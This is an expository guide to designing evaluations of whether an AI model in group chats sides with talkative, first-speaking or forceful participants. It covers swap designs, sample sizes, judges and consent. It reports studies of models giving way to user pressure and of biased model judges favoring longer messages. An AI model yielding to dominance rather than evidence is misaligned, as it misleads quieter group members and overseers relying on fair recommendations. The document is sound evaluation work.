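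People who don't know the purpose of the test should then compare Joel's long and short versions, list the distinct reasons in each and say which makes the better case. If they usually choose the long one, the evaluator should rewrite it. The test also needs some disputes in which the extra words add a new fact, such as a rail strike that morning. A good assistant should respond to the new fact, as with Soumik's complete and cut answers. An assistant that never changes its recommendation may be ignoring the discussion.

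### One dispute in sixteen versions

The evaluator assigns each of three advantages (writing more, speaking first and sounding more forceful) independently to one of the two sides, which gives eight combinations. Swapping which person backs which option doubles that to 16.

In the brief, mild version, the supporter of the early start writes, "I'd prefer nine to four. We'd miss the evening rush and have an hour left for other work." The forceful version begins, "It has to be nine to four." A talkative supporter sends four messages giving the same two reasons, while the other person sends one. One person posts everything before the other begins, so the second person's messages come right before Marta's request.

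In the table, the first three columns show which option's supporter has each advantage. The last two show an imaginary assistant's recommendations.

| Writes more | Speaks first | More forceful | Joel backs 9, Ines backs 10 | Ines backs 9, Joel backs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
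| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

This assistant sides with the more talkative person in 14 of the 16 versions. It sides with the first speaker in ten and the more forceful speaker in ten. It sides with Joel in eight and recommends the early start in eight, so it has no preference for either person or option. It sides against the more talkative person only when the other person both speaks first and sounds more forceful.

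An assistant that simply preferred early starts would recommend 9 every time and side with the talkative person in exactly eight versions. A preference for one option therefore can't move the siding rate away from 50%.

The swap works only if it changes nothing else, so the reasons should be equally true whoever states them. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), which swapped the legal authorities in court cases given to models, acknowledges that this also changed the question. The same would happen here if Joel's reason were his own long commute, because giving that reason to Ines would change the facts.

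Posting in blocks also makes the chat less natural. A second set of disputes, in which Joel and Ines alternate, can show whether the results depend on the block format.

### Degrees of forcefulness

Two levels of forcefulness are enough to explain the method, but a test of an assistant needs more. Huang and Zhang had a user disagree with the assistant in a hesitant, fairly confident or certain tone. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer more often for the hesitant user (35.6 points) than for the certain one (10.8 points), while Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer more often for the certain user (31.2 points) than for the hesitant one (18.5 points). A test with only one forceful wording could be wrong about which tone sways some models more.

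Arguing against the other option may also affect a model differently from arguing for one's own. The models that gave way when a user stated the opposite view were not generally the ones that gave way to "I don't think your answer is right." When models answered in their own words, ranking them by how readily they gave way to each kind of pushback produced two almost unrelated orders. An evaluator should therefore test both "it can't be ten" and "it has to be nine."

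Forcefulness is also different from hostility. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) sets assertiveness and cooperativeness separately for each party, so an assertive person can compete or seek a solution that suits everyone. The mild and forceful versions of Joel should be equally courteous.

Word counts can help check the scripts. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) measured the density of hedges (words like "perhaps"), boosters ("clearly") and maximizers ("absolutely"). These densities should differ between the mild and forceful scripts but not between the short and long ones.

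### What to record

The evaluator should measure siding, answers and summaries in separate copies of each chat, so that one reply doesn't influence the next.

*Siding.* Marta asks the assistant to choose "9 to 4," "10 to 5" or "no recommendation," and a program reads the choice. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* used a similar fixed choice for its two-sided conflicts, so it didn't need a model to score them. The options should appear in both orders. It's best to avoid yes-or-no questions, because Huang and Zhang found that pressure from a user often pushed models toward "no" however the question was worded. Some runs should allow a free reply that ends with a stated choice, since that is closer to normal use.

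One test compares how often the assistant answers each speaker. Before the assistant next replies, a dominant speaker and a quieter one each ask it an equally easy question, such as whether the room has a projector or whether it has a whiteboard. The evaluator then repeats the test with the questions swapped. This test applies only to assistants that decide which messages to answer.

To check whether summaries favor one side, the evaluator should count how often they include each side's reasons. Each side has two reasons, however much it writes, so fair summaries should include both sides' reasons equally often. This avoids the usual problem that longer contributions contain more to summarize. The evaluator should also check that each reason is credited to the right person.

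The assistant's first reply may not show the full extent of its favoritism. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) tested relationship advice by describing situations from both partners' perspectives, and found modest differences at first that widened in follow-up replies. After the assistant recommends some hours, the person whose preferred hours it didn't choose could object once, in fixed wording, and Marta could ask again.

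Some runs should repeat exactly the same version, because a model's answers can vary by chance. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges changed their verdict in roughly 3% to 8% of identical reruns. The swaps show an effect only if they change the recommendation more often than identical reruns do.

### How many disputes

If dominance has no effect and the evaluator assigns it by coin toss, the assistant should side with the dominant person in half of the disputes where it takes a side. Suppose the real rate is 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs

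*n* = [(1.96√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

independent disputes. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level in a two-sided test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

The number depends heavily on the details:

- Detecting a rise to only 55% takes about 783 disputes.
- If the assistant declines to take a side in a fifth of disputes, the evaluator needs 243 to get 194 usable ones.
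- Comparing two assistants, one at 50% and one at 60%, takes about 388 disputes for each.

The same disputes can be used to test amount, order and forcefulness, because the evaluator assigns each separately. But running three tests increases the chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level among them corrects for this, but raises the number of disputes needed from 194 to about 259.

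Rerunning a dispute adds less information than testing a new one. Suppose an evaluator runs one version of each of 50 disputes four times, and results from the same dispute have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 runs contain about as much information as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80 independent ones. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* grouped results from the same prompt in its analysis to account for repeated prompts.

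Running every dispute twice, with the talkative and quiet people swapping options, can reduce the number of disputes needed. Suppose the assistant follows the talkative person both times in 25% of disputes, follows the quiet person both times in 5% and sticks with the same option in the other 70%. It then sides with the talkative person 60% of the time, and a paired test needs about 57 disputes to detect this. If every recommendation changed with the swap, at the same 60% rate, the paired test would need 194 disputes, so 194 is the safer number to plan for.

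A null result from 194 disputes wouldn't prove that an assistant is fair. If it sided with the dominant person exactly half the time, the 95% confidence interval would run from 43% to 57%. Before accepting a null result, the evaluator should run the test on an assistant secretly instructed to favor whoever writes most. If the test doesn't detect that favoritism, its scripts or scoring are too weak.

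### When the talkative person is right

Random assignment prevents talkative people from being right more often on average, but each script must still give both sides equally strong arguments. *BASIL* (2025) warns that a statement added to a prompt to provoke sycophancy may contain valid evidence, in which case the model is right to change its answer.

An evaluator can test for favoritism with disputes that have a checkable answer, assigning the correct answer to the talkative person in half of them and to the quiet person in the other half. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time when the talkative person is right and 70% of the time when the quiet person is. The 20-point gap measures how much the assistant favors the talkative person, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about who is right.

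Measuring accuracy alone would miss favoritism. Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid its arithmetic when challenged and gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing new work. A model that rechecks the facts whenever someone insists may look easy to sway even as it becomes more accurate.

### Names and gender

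Apart from what Joel and Ines write, an assistant might favor the man, the more familiar name or the name listed first among the participants. Swapping which of them is forceful cancels a constant preference for either person, but the assistant could also reward forcefulness in men and penalize it in women. With one man and one woman, those two effects could average to zero.

The evaluator should use many pairs of names, including pairs of men's names, pairs of women's names and neutral labels such as "Member 1" and "Member 2," and report the effect of forcefulness separately for men's and women's names. The order of the participant list should also vary. On a voice assistant, accent, pitch and volume are further cues, so the same actor or synthetic voice should read both parts in different recordings.

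### Does simulated group talk resemble real talk?

The evidence suggests that group chats written by a language model would differ from real ones in ways that matter for this test, although generating hundreds of them would be cheap.

In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 continue 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates for 30 turns each. With ordinary instructions, the models produced far fewer interruptions, misunderstandings and other awkward behaviors than the real speakers. When told to include such behaviors at a realistic rate, they often produced too many. Training GPT-4.1 on real conversations brought its overall scores close to the human ones, but the trained model repeated itself too much.

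Interruption and repetition are two of the main ways people dominate a discussion, so a simulated Joel may be too polite or too repetitive. Simulated quiet people may also talk too much. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, the human chats about the Wason puzzle averaged 28 turns and 260 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about nine tokens per turn. The model groups averaged five to 13 turns and 370 to 940 tokens. Their average message was about 3.8 to 8.5 times as long as the human average, depending on the models in the group. The model groups also followed majorities more, shared less of the information that only one member had, and settled on an answer sooner.

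Simulations may also distort order effects. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared chats simulated by eight models with human chats. The simulated chats were more positive and repetitive, and topics raised in the first few turns persisted longer. If a model writes the whole script, the other characters may keep returning to the first speaker's point. The assistant would then have more reason to follow that speaker, even if it had no order bias.

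A simulated group chat that looks real isn't necessarily a good substitute for a human one. In Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues' *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people mistook model-written Reddit discussions for human ones 39% of the time. The imitations were fairly convincing, but this result doesn't show that the simulated people influenced one another as real people do. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) warns against using group simulators to make claims about real teams without human validation.

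A script for a swap test only has to give the assistant a realistic input, not predict how a group would behave. The best source is real disputes from people who have agreed to their use, with the evaluator changing only who dominates. Short scripts by human writers are the next best. Model-written scripts are useful for trying out the method, but an evaluator who relies on them should check that the results also hold on a smaller set of real chats.

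A live experiment could then confirm the main result. The researchers would privately ask one randomly chosen member of each group to do at least half the talking, and compare how the assistant treats that member with how it treats the others. They couldn't hold the content fixed, because people who talk more usually contribute more content. But they would learn how the assistant responds to dominance combined with its usual consequences.

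### Who scores the replies

A program can score fixed-choice answers, but free replies and summaries need a judge, and a language model is a risky judge of group conversations. In *Simple Agents, Biased Judges* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026), people and three language models compared 319 pairs of simulated group chats. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, people agreed with one another at 0.29 and with the models at only 0.11 to 0.18. People called 21% of the pairs ties, while the models almost never did. The models also tended to prefer chats with longer messages.

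In another test, two of the models preferred GPT-5.1's chats to Qwen 3 30B's in all ten comparisons, even though the researchers had randomly shuffled the order of GPT-5.1's messages. A model that can overlook this is a poor choice to judge who led a discussion. But these models were judging how natural and engaging the chats were, a much vaguer question than which hours an assistant recommended.

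Models can do better on narrower questions. Cheng and colleagues had three people label 750 examples of specific behaviors, such as accepting a questionable premise, and GPT-4o matched the majority label at least 83% of the time for each behavior. But a model that agrees with people about which chats contain more of a behavior may still miscount it. Kamoi and colleagues' judge, o4-mini, ranked conversations by their number of interruptions much as people did, but found only 12 interruptions where people found about 33.

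The scorer's own preference for length or formatting could lead it to find favoritism where there is none. The simplest remedy is to show the scorer only the assistant's reply and a neutral list of the two positions, so that it can't reward Joel for writing more. The evaluator should also replace names with codes and present the positions in both orders. Using both orders matters because, in *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight model judges gave inconsistent verdicts in an average of 31% of comparisons when the two replies were swapped.

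Two people should also score a random sample of replies without knowing which speaker was dominant. If the model's scores differ from theirs more often in the talkative person's favor than against it, people should score every reply. The final tally should group results by who wrote more, not by which position appeared first. In Soumik's padded pairs, the longer answer came first in 34 of 50 cases, so counting by position would have mixed the effects of order and length.

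### Testing deployed assistants from logs

A developer with access to real group chats can calculate answer rates, siding rates and shares of summaries, then run the regression described earlier. This shows how the assistant behaves with real people, but the developer can't separate the effect of dominance from the effect of content using logs alone.

Suppose talkative members are right in 60% of disputes. An assistant that always backs the right person will side with them 60% of the time without any favoritism. Another assistant could reach the same 60% by favoring longer arguments in disputes where both sides have equally good cases. Conversely, if quiet members speak up only when they are sure and are right 60% of the time, an assistant that sides with each group equally often looks fair but backs quiet members less often than it should.

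An evaluator can run an experiment on logged chats by replaying them. The evaluator cuts off a real chat just before one of the assistant's replies and has the same version of the assistant answer several copies of it. One copy leaves out Joel's repeated messages, another swaps the names, and an unchanged copy serves as the control. This extends Huang and Zhang's method, which uses two versions of a conversation that are identical except that one omits a line from the user. The replay should stop after the assistant's new reply, because people wrote the later messages in response to the original chat.

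Swapping names in a real chat can create contradictions, for example if someone refers to "her" proposal or Joel mentions his own budget. People need to check each altered copy before the assistant sees it. For a consumer app, the evaluator should run the copies through the app itself, since its hidden instructions may differ from those of the developer interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* includes a browser program that does this, starting a fresh conversation for each prompt.

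Developers can also randomize some things in live use without deceiving anyone. When Joel and Ines both have questions waiting, the software could choose at random whose question reaches the model first. Comparing the replies would measure the effect of order on real requests, but not the effect of talkativeness, because the developer doesn't control how much people say.

Consent is harder to get for group chats than for private ones, because the person who installed the assistant can't agree for everyone else. Each member should know what the evaluator will read, why and for how long, and should be able to refuse without losing access to the assistant. At work, the request should come from someone other than the boss, since employees may not feel free to say no. European data protection law requires consent to be freely given, which is often doubtful when an employer asks an employee. Recording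 a meeting may require further permission, depending on the country or state.

If one member refuses, leaving out the whole chat is safer than deleting only that person's messages, which leaves other people's replies to them and changes everyone's speaking share. But groups with a domineering member may be the least likely to agree unanimously, in which case the remaining chats would make the assistant look fairer than it is.

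Replacing names with codes doesn't make people anonymous, because teammates can still recognize a message by its content, as they would Ines's, the only one about stairs. Where possible, the evaluator should calculate the counts inside the organization's own systems, keep the text there, and publish only totals across many groups. Managers shouldn't receive scores for individual employees, because that could turn a test of the assistant into a record of who talks too much.
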